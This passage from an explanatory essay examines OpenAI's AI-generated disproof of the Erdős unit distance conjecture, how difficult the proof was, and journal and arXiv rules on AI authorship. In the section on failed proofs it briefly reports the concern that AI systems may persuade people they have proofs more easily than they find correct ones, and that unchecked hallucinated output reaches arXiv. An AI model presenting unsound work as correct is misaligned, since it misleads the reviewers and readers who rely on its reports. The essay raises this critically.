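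Tsimerman looked for a counterexample himself, at Alexeev's suggestion, and failed. This is some evidence against Wood's view, although his search was brief. He explains that even someone who has the general idea can set up the construction in many ways, and must decide how big the primes and the window should be, whether to take large products, and how much splitting to require, since more splitting makes the fields harder to build. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But the group Wood imagines would have had more people and more time, so she could still be right.

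Bloom lists what a single mathematician would have needed. They would have had to

- spend significant time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had always said it was true
- think it worth exploring other number fields at length
- know enough class field theory to see that existing results could supply the towers.

None of these four conditions is remarkable alone, but few people met all of them. Most are already met in Wood's thought experiment, because number theorists who set out to find a counterexample know which answer to aim for and roughly which tools to use.

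On originality, Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", while Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". The two assessments can be reconciled, since most of the tools already existed but the companion paper identifies the growing degree of the fields as a novel ingredient.

Later simplifications can make the problem look easier than it was. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes Alpöge's one-page argument, which refutes the strong form of the conjecture using fields built from square roots, without class field towers. A team of AI systems wrote the Lean formalization in one working day in June. But nobody found the argument in the 80 years before OpenAI's announcement, when most people thought no counterexample existed.

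Buzzard describes a similar reaction to another AI counterexample, which answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. Because the answer was easy, a colleague at lunch concluded that people hadn't spent enough time on the question and that it therefore wasn't very interesting. Buzzard didn't tell the colleague that he had once spent a week working hard on it.

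### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers tries to make this kind of comparison more precise. He, Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri have been discussing an informal idea that one might call "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof would be the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it.

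One objection to measuring only the length of the hint is that an expert without a k-bit hint can try all 2^k possible hints in turn, so the hint saves only that search. Gowers therefore suggests a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hint.

In an invented example, one unit of time is how long it takes to try one hint. An expert would need a million units with no help, 5,000 with a good 10-bit hint and 100 with a detailed 20-bit hint.

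| Length of hint, k | 2^k | Time with the hint, t | 2^k + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,000 | 6,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 1,048,676 |

The natural choice is the lowest total, so this proof would have difficulty 6,024. The 20-bit hint saves the expert more time, but finding it by blind search would take so long that the total would be higher.

For the unit distance proof, Gowers imagines an expert getting these hints:

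1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Let the degree of the number fields grow along a sequence, while keeping the norms of the prime ideals bounded.

Gowers thinks the first hint, to look for a counterexample, should count for more than one bit because it would have surprised people, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof. If experts had put the chance of a counterexample at 1 in 16, for example, the hint would be worth four bits.

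Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance conjecture, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The conjecture implies that n points must have nearly n distinct distances, because no single distance could account for many of the pairs. Guth and Katz had proved that consequence, so Gowers expected someone to eventually prove the conjecture too. In hindsight this was weak evidence, since a false statement can have true consequences.

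The second hint is very generic and leads fairly quickly to other number fields. The third came from Sawin, who thought it would have helped him make substantial progress but probably wouldn't have turned the rest into an exercise. Gowers suspects the whole sequence is fairly short even with more hints added, because many of the remaining ideas were in the literature. An expert would need either no hint for these or just the advice to look something up.

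He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need quite a bit more, since it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. It also gave combinatorial geometry new tools that led to solutions of many other problems. Gowers's first reaction fits this ranking. He misheard Bubeck on the Zoom call and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture and that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it.

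The measure helps state the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Nobody has calculated 2^k + t for either proof, and Gowers says he is "speculating wildly". The value also depends heavily on who counts as an expert. "Look it up" is enough of a hint for someone who already knows about class field towers, but many people who had worked on unit distances didn't know about them.

### Whether a short or easy proof counts against acceptance

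Gowers ranks OpenAI's proof below Guth and Katz's, which the *Annals* published in 2015. He recommends OpenAI's proof to the *Annals* in the same few pages, so he evidently doesn't think the ranking disqualifies it. A result can fall well short of Guth and Katz's and still be good enough for the journal.

Litt compares the solution to two short, clever proofs of famous conjectures. Zeev Dvir proved the finite field Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a line in every direction must be large. His five-page proof appeared in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2009. Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, which is about how different measures of the complexity of a yes-or-no function are related. His seven-page proof appeared in the *Annals* in 2019.

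Dvir's paper is the weaker precedent. It introduced a method that others, including Guth and Katz, went on to use widely, whereas Bloom is disappointed that the unit distance proof has no new geometric tool of this kind. Huang's paper is closer, since its central argument is a clever use of fairly standard linear algebra. Both papers prove conjectures rather than disprove them, but journals don't always hold counterexamples to a higher standard. Also in 2019, the *Annals* published a five-page paper by Yaroslav Shitov with counterexamples to Hedetniemi's conjecture, a claim about colouring graphs that had been open for more than 50 years.

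Leading journals have published solutions of famous problems even when the argument was short or turned out to have been within reach. Even if Wood is right about what experts could have done, they hadn't done it, and referees normally credit a paper for solving a problem that many good mathematicians had tried. It is fairly likely that the *Annals* or a journal of similar standing would have accepted a human version of this paper, probably after asking for better references and perhaps for some of the simplifications that Sawin and others later found.

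### The failed proofs that readers do not see

Wood raises a broader concern about AI proofs. The announcement of one correct proof doesn't show how often an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct argument, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this.

Epoch AI makes a similar point about AI results on Erdős's problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many of these problems it gave the model or how often the model returned a wrong proof. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%.

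Earlier, in 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

This warning isn't a reason to reject the unit distance proof, which has passed every check so far. Referees don't ask human authors how many wrong proofs they tried first. The warning matters more for later papers. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. OpenAI was able to get leading experts to look at its proof within days, partly because the problem was famous and the argument was short. Wang suspects that they would have been less willing to check the details if even the digested version had been a bit longer. An editor would find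 it much harder to get that kind of attention for an ordinary submission.

Formal verification could do some of this work. When a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to Grothendieck's question, he said he wasn't reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. It arrived four hours later, and he checked it in less than five minutes. The unit distance proof is a harder case. Its complete Lean version came 37 days after the announcement, and an editor who had insisted on one in May could not have known the wait would be so short.

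## What journal rules allow, and what was reported about refusals

No public record shows that OpenAI submitted its unit distance manuscript to a journal or that a journal refused it. Journals have rules about who can be listed as an author and how authors must report their use of AI. Under those rules, some journals couldn't accept the manuscript in its present form, but the rules don't bar journals from publishing a theorem that an AI proved.

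### Whether any journal refused the proof

Much of the praise for the proof was conditional, starting with Gowers's remark about what he would have told the *Annals of Mathematics* if a human had written the paper. Devlin, in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, says the result would be publishable in a leading research journal if a human mathematician had produced it. Devlin doesn't mention any journal that declined the proof, but readers could easily conclude that some had, because these conditions suggest that the AI's version is unpublishable. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* omits Gowers's condition from the headline but includes it in the article.

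The closest thing to a report of a refusal is a comment on Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter about mathematics and AI. The commenter discusses "restricting the admission for publication in mathematics journals to humans only" and argues that people could still cite AI results such as the unit distance solution. The commenter is giving an opinion about what journals should do. The comment is from August, after OpenAI had released ten further results, so it can't be the source of anything people believed in May.

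None of these accounts names a journal, an editor or a date. A journal could still have rejected the proof privately, because journals keep submissions confidential and usually only the author can disclose them. But there is currently no evidence that journals refused the proof, and the claim most likely arose because people combined the conditional praise with the general rule against AI authors.

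The news aggregator Particle.news reports the opposite in *OpenAI Model Finds Counterexample to Decades‑Old Unit Distance Conjecture*, writing that OpenAI researchers and outside mathematicians "have submitted the work to academic journals for review". It gives no source and names no journal. The plural "journals" is also odd, since mathematicians normally submit a paper to one journal at a time. The aggregator may have mistaken the outside checking for peer review, or it may have meant the companion paper or Sawin's paper, whose authors could submit them in the ordinary way. Without confirmation, the claim isn't worth relying on.

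A week after the announcement, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow was still writing about what OpenAI should do "if" it published the paper. His post, *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), appeared on Computational Complexity, a blog he shares with William Gasarch. He might not have known about a submission, but he was more likely than most to hear of one because he had been in touch with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about the author line.

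OpenAI certainly posted the manuscript on its own website. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) insist that posting a result is different from submitting it to the processes by which mathematicians vet and absorb new work. They were writing about a later release, in October, of 722 AI-generated manuscripts at once by OpenAI. The May proof got far more expert attention than most of those are likely to get, but the distinction still applies to it, because a journal can only reject a paper that has been submitted.

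### What a journal might object to

A journal could turn down an AI-generated proof for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the journal objects to listing an AI or a company as an author, people have to be named instead, though the two objections differ because a company, unlike an AI, can enter into contracts. If it objects to AI-written prose, someone has to rewrite the paper, whoever is listed as an author. If the editor finds the paper too weak, too long or badly referenced, changing the listed authors won't help.

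Rules against AI authors are common and explicit. Rules against company authors are rarer, partly because few companies try to be the sole author of a mathematics paper. The policies described below contain no general ban on AI-written prose, though many mathematicians dislike it. Sawin says in Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* that most of his colleagues don't want AI to write their papers, both for "personal credibility and accountability" and because they can't yet fully trust it. He thinks someone who uses an AI-generated idea should still express their own understanding of it.

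### The *Annals of Mathematics*

Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* include an AI policy of four sentences. Under it,

- every manuscript must include an AI-use declaration
- if an AI tool contributed an idea or proof, the authors should describe it and specify where it is in the paper
- AI agents cannot be named authors
- authors must be human and take full responsibility for the content, including its correctness and the "integrity and accuracy of its citations".

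The journal's instruction to describe an AI's proof and give its location implies that it does not refuse such proofs. The policy also sets no minimum for the human share of the work. Read literally, it lets a person submit a theorem proved entirely by a model, as long as that person declares this and takes responsibility for every line. The editors could still read the policy more strictly or reject the paper for other reasons.

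The policy is undated. On the same page, the journal announces a new submission system and says papers from before 22 August 2026 will stay in the old database, so someone edited the page around that date or later. The AI section could be much older, or it could be a response to the events of the summer, so the page doesn't establish whether the *Annals* had this policy on 20 May, when Gowers's remark appeared. An archived copy from the spring might settle this.

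When Gowers assumed a human author, he set aside a written prohibition if the rule already existed, or only a convention if it didn't. Either way, anyone submitting the proof today has to satisfy the rule's current text.

### COPE and other publishers

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on research integrity, has said since 2023 that AI tools cannot be listed as authors. Its reasons are that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the submitted work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare whether it has conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Fortnow quotes these reasons in Computational Complexity and adds that most publishers follow COPE's position.

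These reasons don't apply to a company. OpenAI can own copyright, sign a licence and declare a conflict of interest, which it would clearly have here because the paper advertises its product. COPE's position therefore rules out the model as an author but doesn't by itself rule out OpenAI.

In 2023, two large publishers of mathematics ruled out AI as an author. Springer Nature, whose journals include *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, a likely venue for a paper on unit distances, announced that large language models do not meet its authorship criteria and that authors should document any use of them. Cambridge University Press, which publishes the *Forum of Mathematics* journals, announced that AI does not meet its authorship requirements because authors must be accountable, and it required authors to declare and explain any use of AI. Both publishers were responding to researchers who had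 begun to list ChatGPT as a co-author, and did not have in mind a model that could prove a famous theorem.

### The Association for Computing Machinery

The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM, is the main professional society for computer scientists and a major publisher in the field. Its rules are the most detailed of those that commentators have applied to OpenAI's work. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, written in August, reproduces them at length. Each author has to meet three criteria:

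- They are an identifiable human being. A pen name is acceptable if the ACM has accurate contact details, but anonymous authorship is not, and the ACM "does not currently permit collective authorship".
- They made substantial and demonstrable intellectual contributions to some part of the work. The ACM's examples are contributing to the conception, design and analysis of a study and taking part in drafting or revising the manuscript.
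- They take full responsibility for all of the content.

The ACM treats it as a violation to leave out someone who meets the authorship criteria (ghost authorship) or to add someone who doesn't (gift authorship). People who helped in smaller ways can appear in the acknowledgements, with a description of what they did.

The unit distance paper would be more likely to go to a mathematics journal than to an ACM journal. Silicon Reckoner discusses the ACM's rules because OpenAI's August release also contained results in theoretical computer science, and concludes that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of them in an ACM journal. That seems right. OpenAI had just argued that human authorship would misrepresent proofs generated entirely by its system, so it couldn't follow the ACM's rules for such proofs without contradicting its stated view.

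The ACM is stricter than the *Annals* because it also requires an intellectual contribution. Someone who had only read a model's proof and agreed to defend it could sign the paper under the wording of the *Annals* policy.

### arXiv's penalty for unchecked output

arXiv can suspend people for what they post. On 15 May, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Ars Technica (2026) reported that Thomas Dietterich, a moderator who also serves on arXiv's editorial advisory council, had announced a penalty for inappropriate AI-produced content. It consisted of a one-year ban, followed by a permanent requirement that the person's later papers pass peer review before arXiv would host them.

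Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. After the year, an author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will want work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Sigurðsson's account is probably the better guide to practice, since it is later and more detailed.

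arXiv acts only on "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. It uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers it misses. CERN Courier describes this as enforcement of existing policy rather than a new rule.

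The penalty is for failing to check AI output, so authors can use AI heavily without incurring it. Nothing reported about OpenAI's manuscript comes close to warranting it. Wood complains that the manuscript omitted papers it should have cited, which is a different fault from citing papers that don't exist.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. For a paper from a team of thousands, it would not suspend everyone. It would rely on the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted the paper without clearance, and might suspend that person as well. A company that signs as a single author would presumably get similar treatment, but it would then be up to the company to say which of its employees was at fault.

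Since 2023, arXiv has asked people not to list generative AI tools as authors. It has been less strict about companies, and in 2023 it hosted OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report with "OpenAI" as the only listed author, although the report named its contributors near the end.

### Four possible submissions

The table applies these rules to four versions of the unit distance proof. It covers eligibility only, not the chance of acceptance.

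| Submission | *Annals* | COPE | ACM | arXiv | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, signed by the model | Stopped: AI agents cannot be authors | Stopped: an AI tool cannot take responsibility | Stopped: no identifiable human | Stopped: no AI tools as authors | Human authors, a declaration, an abstract and references |
| OpenAI's manuscript, signed "OpenAI" | Stopped: authors must be human | Not stopped | Stopped: no collective authorship | Probably eligible | Named people who take full responsibility |
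| The same manuscript, signed by named staff, with a declaration | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible if every signer contributed substantially | Eligible | At the ACM, listing everyone who qualifies and nobody else |
| The companion paper | Eligible with a declaration | Eligible | Eligible | Already posted | An AI-use declaration that meets the journal's format |

The model's answer also has smaller problems. The *Annals* requires an abstract and a bibliography, and the references in OpenAI's manuscript were added only in later editing. An author of an accepted paper also has to sign a copyright agreement, which a model cannot do. If a person signed the three pages and added the missing parts, the *Annals* policy would not require them to reword the mathematics, but a referee very likely would because the text is so dense.

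The *Annals* requires authors to be human, which is the obstacle for OpenAI's manuscript. The ban on AI agents doesn't apply, because the manuscript credits the proof to the model but doesn't list it as an author. Fortnow makes the same distinction and compares the manuscript's author line to that of the paper in which CERN's ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson. That paper has only "ATLAS Collaboration" at the top but lists nearly three thousand names at the end, while OpenAI's manuscript has no such list.

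Mathematics has its own precedent for a collective name. In 2012 the *Annals* published a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics, under the name D. H. J. Polymath, which stood for the participants in an open online project that Gowers had started. The present wording, "authors must be human", might still allow that, since everyone behind the name was human and anyone could look up their contributions online. It less plausibly covers a corporation whose contributors are mostly unidentified.

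Fortnow suggests that OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle the legal matters that COPE raises. This would meet the requirement that authors be human, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that they take full responsibility for the paper. The *Annals* policy makes every author answerable for the proof and its citations, and an engineer who worked on the model's training data may be unable to judge an argument about class field towers. ATLAS can list thousands of people because particle physicists accept a looser standard of individual responsibility.

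A short author list would fit the rules better. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Gasarch suggested that perhaps Lijie Chen, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney should have been the authors. He gave way when Bubeck objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company. Sellke and Sawhney verified the proof, so they could reasonably take responsibility for it. Chen ran the model, and would also need to have studied the argument to take responsibility.

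AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, describes a norm in the profession that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The *Annals* policy explicitly requires only that authors take full responsibility, though it would be reckless to do so without understanding and verifying the proof.

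A short author list might not meet the ACM's contribution requirement. Checking a proof and reorganizing it for readers might well count as analysis and revision, but starting the model probably would not. The ACM would also want the names of the people who edited the manuscript if their work was substantial enough, and OpenAI has not identified them.

The declaration would be easy to write because OpenAI's manuscript already has a "Statement on AI Use" and reproduces the model's answer word for word. The authors could point an editor to the exact proof that came from the AI. They should probably add that Codex helped with the rewriting.

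Journals differ in how much detail they want. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences urgently need to make detailed disclosure mandatory, and that academics should treat it as a serious part of research. He opens by disclosing that he used GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks including checking facts, finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and that all of the writing is human. A declaration for the unit distance proof would have to report a much larger AI contribution, but it could follow the same pattern.

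The signers would also have to deal with Wood's complaint about missing references, since the *Annals* policy makes them responsible for the citations even if they declare that the model wrote the proof.

The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, has the fewest obstacles to publication. Nine identifiable people sign it, and they wrote its proof themselves. In the abstract, they describe it as a "short, digested, human-verified version" of an OpenAI-generated counterexample, which makes the origin of the idea clear. For the *Annals*, they would only need a declaration covering the model's proof, the use of Codex and the reference that ChatGPT found. An editor might, as a matter of taste, ask them to shorten or drop the personal reflections that take up more than half of the paper, but these do not affect its eligibility.

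The theorem could therefore enter the journal literature without OpenAI changing the author line on its manuscript. If a journal accepted the companion paper, there would be a refereed proof that nine people take responsibility for, with a clear statement that a model found the original. OpenAI's manuscript could stay on its website as the historical source.

### AI-generated proofs that journals accepted

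Journals published proofs found by computers long before language models existed. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. McCune published the proof under his own name the following year in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*. He had written the program and set up the search, so he had a stronger claim to authorship than someone who types a question into a finished model.

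At least one mathematician, Doron Zeilberger, has for decades listed his computer as an author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. In 1990 the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* published a two-page proof of an identity called Dixon's theorem with Ekhad as the sole author. The joke worked because readers knew to contact Zeilberger. Under the current *Annals* policy, he would have to list himself as the author instead.

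The closest recent parallel to the unit distance case comes from Axiom Math, which builds a system called AxiomProver. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (26 May 2026) reports Axiom's claim that five leading journals have accepted proofs that its technology produced. People wrote the journal articles. The company also had papers under review, eight on arXiv and six more in preparation.

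AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and searches for a proof, while a separate checker verifies each step. Human mathematicians then write a conventional paper to go with the formal proof. Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician, told Axios that in some cases the system has produced a complete verified proof for an open research problem on its own in roughly 24 hours. It isn't clear whether any of the five accepted papers came from one of those cases.

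This arrangement avoids most of the objections a journal could raise. Human authors take responsibility for the paper, people wrote the prose, and Lean checks the formal proof, so referees can concentrate on whether the result is worth publishing. OpenAI could do much the same with the unit distance proof now that a complete Lean version exists, if some of its staff were willing to be named as authors.

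The dates also count against the idea that journals were refusing proofs simply because AI generated them. Axios published its report six days after OpenAI's announcement, and refereeing is slow, so editors had probably been considering these papers since well before the unit distance result drew wide attention to the question.

However, the evidence for the acceptances is limited. Axios relies on the company's account and doesn't name the journals. Backlist's *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals*, a brief listing, places the five papers in algebraic geometry, representation theory, number theory and combinatorics. It calls the journals "solid", while Axios calls them "leading". Without the titles, it is hard to judge how selective the journals are, how much of each proof the system found by itself, or what the human authors told the editors about its role.

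## Whether an AI system can be an author

Journals currently refuse to list AI systems as authors, and the mathematicians behind Axiom's papers avoided the problem by listing themselves as authors. Mathematicians disagree about whether journals are right to refuse. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "author", which can mean whoever takes responsibility for a paper or whoever produced its content.

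### The argument from accountability

The usual argument against AI authors is short:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.

COPE's position is a version of this, and on this view authorship doesn't depend on how much the AI contributed. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text that is itself a mixture of human and AI work, argues that an AI can supply language, structure, criticism and even ideas without becoming an author. Someone also has to be accountable for the sources, the errors and the decision to publish, and for that paper it was the human.

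Answering for a proof includes explaining the argument and fixing mistakes, and AI models can already do some of this. The people who raised Sawin's exponent in May had ChatGPT work through his argument and modify it. A reader who found a gap in a proof today might well get a repair from a model faster than from a human author.

The other part is bearing the consequences, and here the second premise is much stronger. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner argues that accountability means something only if it can make a difference to whoever is held accountable, and that it can make no difference to software running on a server. If arXiv bans a mathematician for a year, the mathematician loses something, but a ban on a model would hurt the people who wanted to post its work.

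COPE's reasons are partly legal. An ethics consultancy that commented on Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity objected that people in this debate need to decide whether their concern is legal or ethical, because laws change. If a legislature let AI systems sign contracts, COPE's point about copyright would no longer apply, though the commenter's point about consequences probably still would.

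The first premise has an awkward exception, because the ACM's rules allow a journal to list someone who died before publication, with the permission of the estate or next of kin. That person can't correct errors or face professional consequences for them. Defenders of the premise can reply that the person was able to take responsibility while alive, and that an AI system never was. Still, the exception suggests that a journal only needs somebody to answer for the whole paper, and requiring this of every listed author is a further choice.

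Terence Tao would require more of the human authors. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the written version of his July public lecture, posted in August. In the lecture, he argued that nobody should publish a result whose authors can't give "a clear, expert-level talk" on it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. The unit distance proof easily meets this standard, since Sawin and several others have explained it in print.

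The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a harder case. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with Claude, the company's AI. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read through the 17 million lines of the Lean proof, and quotes Buzzard's comment that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge can vouch for the formal statement and confirm that Lean accepted the proof. That is much less responsibility than mathematicians normally take for a theorem, so a human name on a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone can answer for the argument.

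### The argument from truthful attribution

The opposing argument is that the author line should truthfully identify who produced the work. On this view, listing only human names in the unit distance case misleads readers, because the model produced the proof.

The claim about the model is about as solid as such claims get. OpenAI's manuscript reproduces a complete proof that the model wrote before anyone at the company had read it closely. (The claim would be false of the companion paper, whose signatories wrote a different proof.)

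A human name on an AI-generated paper could mislead readers about whether that person had the idea and understands the field. Readers normally infer both from a name on a paper, and hiring committees rely on the same inference. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) asks why provenance should matter if two papers are identical but one is "AI-vegan", written with no AI, and the other is entirely AI-generated. Both establish the same theorem, but the generated paper is not necessarily evidence that anyone engaged with the mathematics in the familiar way.

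*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports AI-guided proofs in the theory of Banach spaces, contains the apparently contrary claim that once somebody has responsibly verified a theorem, its primary mathematical value shouldn't depend on whether it came from pencil and paper or from an AI system. That seems right, but it is a claim about the theorem, and a reader who values the two identical papers equally can still want to know which of the two people to hire.

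Vladimir Lazić, a mathematician at Saarland University, opposes any use of AI in mathematics, but he shares OpenAI's view that people shouldn't sign proofs they didn't find. In *Where I Stand on AI* (2026), he attacks the many recent papers that carry human names and the motto "AI generated, human verified". He compares this practice to a professor giving a problem to a PhD student, who struggles for months and writes up a solution. The professor thanks the student, makes aesthetic changes and posts the paper as sole author, describing it as "student generated, professor verified" and accepting sole responsibility for its correctness.

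The professor in this story is fully accountable and has even disclosed where the proof came from, but almost everyone would still call it misconduct. So accountability can't be sufficient for authorship, though it may be necessary.

Lazić expects the obvious reply that a professor who takes credit for a student's work harms someone with a career to lose, while taking credit for a model's work harms nobody. He answers that the same people describe "conversations with AI" and happily discuss whether it is sentient, which is more of a jab than an argument. A better argument is that the paper goes on the professor's publication list like any other and makes the professor look able to solve such problems, whether a student or a machine did the work.

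The argument from truthful attribution supports the conclusion that a human-only author line misleads, but not that an AI belongs on the line. A clear statement elsewhere in the paper might correct the false impression as well as listing the AI would. Lazić concludes that nobody should post such papers, and OpenAI put its own name on its May manuscript.

### Why both arguments can be right

The two arguments rest on different views of what the author line is for, so they are not opposite answers to one question, though they may look that way. In the accountability argument, the line identifies who will answer for the paper, and in the truthfulness argument it records where the work came from.

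A journal can also require both a substantial intellectual contribution and full responsibility, as the ACM does. Under such a rule, the model's proof has no author, because the model can't take responsibility for it and the staff who checked it didn't produce it. Further facts about who did what in April and May wouldn't change this. Someone who contributed explanations and references to the longer manuscript might qualify as an author of the manuscript, but not of the proof it contains.

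### The Leiden Declaration

The best-known defence of human authorship is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a September 2025 conference on mechanization and mathematical research at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote the text over the next eight months. The anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group, described the drafting as "long, arduous" in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

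The Declaration appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but most of the drafting preceded the announcement. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the field's main international body, endorsed the Declaration, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by late July.

The working group's eleven recommendations to individual mathematicians include one headed "Affirm the humanity of authorship", which begins, "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". The group adds that mathematicians should not give either to automated systems, because AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. Under a separate recommendation, the human authors alone remain responsible for correctness and for complete and accurate citations.

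This is clear enough as a rule about responsibility, but harder to apply to credit. In its list of values, the working group describes results as attributable to "specific authors" who take credit for the discovery and assume responsibility for its correctness. But the labour it invokes in defence of human authorship is collective. For the unit distance proof, that labour would include the work of Golod and Shafarevich, the people who built the model, and many mathematicians whose papers were probably in its training data. Fortnow considered listing the mathematicians behind the training data but decided against it, because papers cite the work they rely on and don't add its writers as co-authors. The collective labour is a reason for good citations, but it doesn't determine who should be listed as an author.

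David Bachman, a mathematician who broadly shares the Declaration's values, thinks its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than they protect those values. In his newsletter post *The Leiden Declaration* (2026), he points out that papers normally cite only the results they use directly, not the earlier results those depend on. As AI-generated papers accumulate and cite one another, human work will move further down the citation chain, even if every paper follows the rules. Bachman would rather mathematicians develop new forms of recognition than defend the present ones.

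The working group hasn't changed the clause in response to such criticism. The September version of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* has the same wording.

### Harris's political defence

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, belonged to the working group and writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), he defends the authorship clause without claiming that anyone could prove it. He argues that the notion of an author is a social convention, and cites Michel Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?", which treats it as a product of a particular history. People who sign the Declaration are expressing values, and Harris calls this a political decision in Aristotle's sense, meaning one about the common good.

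His best evidence comes from particle physics, and he takes it from the historian Peter Galison. In 1988, several years before it had any measurements, the collaboration running a detector at Stanford decided that every physicist in the group would be an author of its physics papers, while engineers would be added only to the first. In 1994 another collaboration, DØ at Fermilab, required its authors to contribute twelve hours a week to a mixed list of activities. The physicists had to choose that figure because it couldn't be derived from the concept of an author.

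These examples support Harris's claim that communities decide who counts as an author. But they would equally support a community that decided to list AI systems as authors. Harris seems to accept this, since he expects the matter to be settled "by political means". His defence therefore shows that journals are entitled to a human-only rule, but he needs other reasons to show that the rule is a good one. He offers two, while calling his own analysis "beside the point".

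Harris thinks only an entity that intends to be an author should count as one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. The example is less convincing for a model that received a problem and worked through many approaches before it found a proof, because the result was not an accident. People probably don't need to intend to be authors either. When editors publish a mathematician's private notebooks after the mathematician's death, they name the mathematician as the author, whether or not the notebooks were meant for readers.

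Harris's other reason concerns responsibility. After a tank at a Union Carbide plant leaked poisonous gas near Bhopal, courts spent decades deciding who was to blame, and nobody suggested blaming the tank. This is a good argument against letting a company shift blame onto its model, but it doesn't show whether a model can deserve credit, because the tank had done nothing that anyone might want to credit it for.

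### What Gowers and Hales think

Harris names two prominent mathematicians as opponents of the clause, Gowers and Thomas Hales. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and later led the project to verify the proof by computer. According to Harris, both think AI systems should be eligible as authors, and both cite the unit distance counterexample as a result whose legitimate author is an AI.

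In his 26 July blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers explains why he didn't sign the declaration although he had attended the Leiden workshop. He agrees with almost all of its eleven recommendations but is unsure about the authorship clause, and writes that he doesn't really know what it means. He asks whether mathematicians should affirm the humanity of authorship for the unit distance proof. He writes that people explained the proof wonderfully and that the model used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that the solution has not been credited to a human, "and nor should it be in my view".

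Gowers doesn't propose naming an AI as an author anywhere in the post. Harris's main evidence is a passage in which Gowers imagines a more autonomous AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes its solutions. Gowers concludes that a human would have nothing left to take credit or responsibility for, but he doesn't assign either to the AI. A commenter on Harris's post wrote that nothing indicated Gowers opposed restricting journal authorship to humans. The commenter is right about the text, though Gowers doesn't support the restriction there either.

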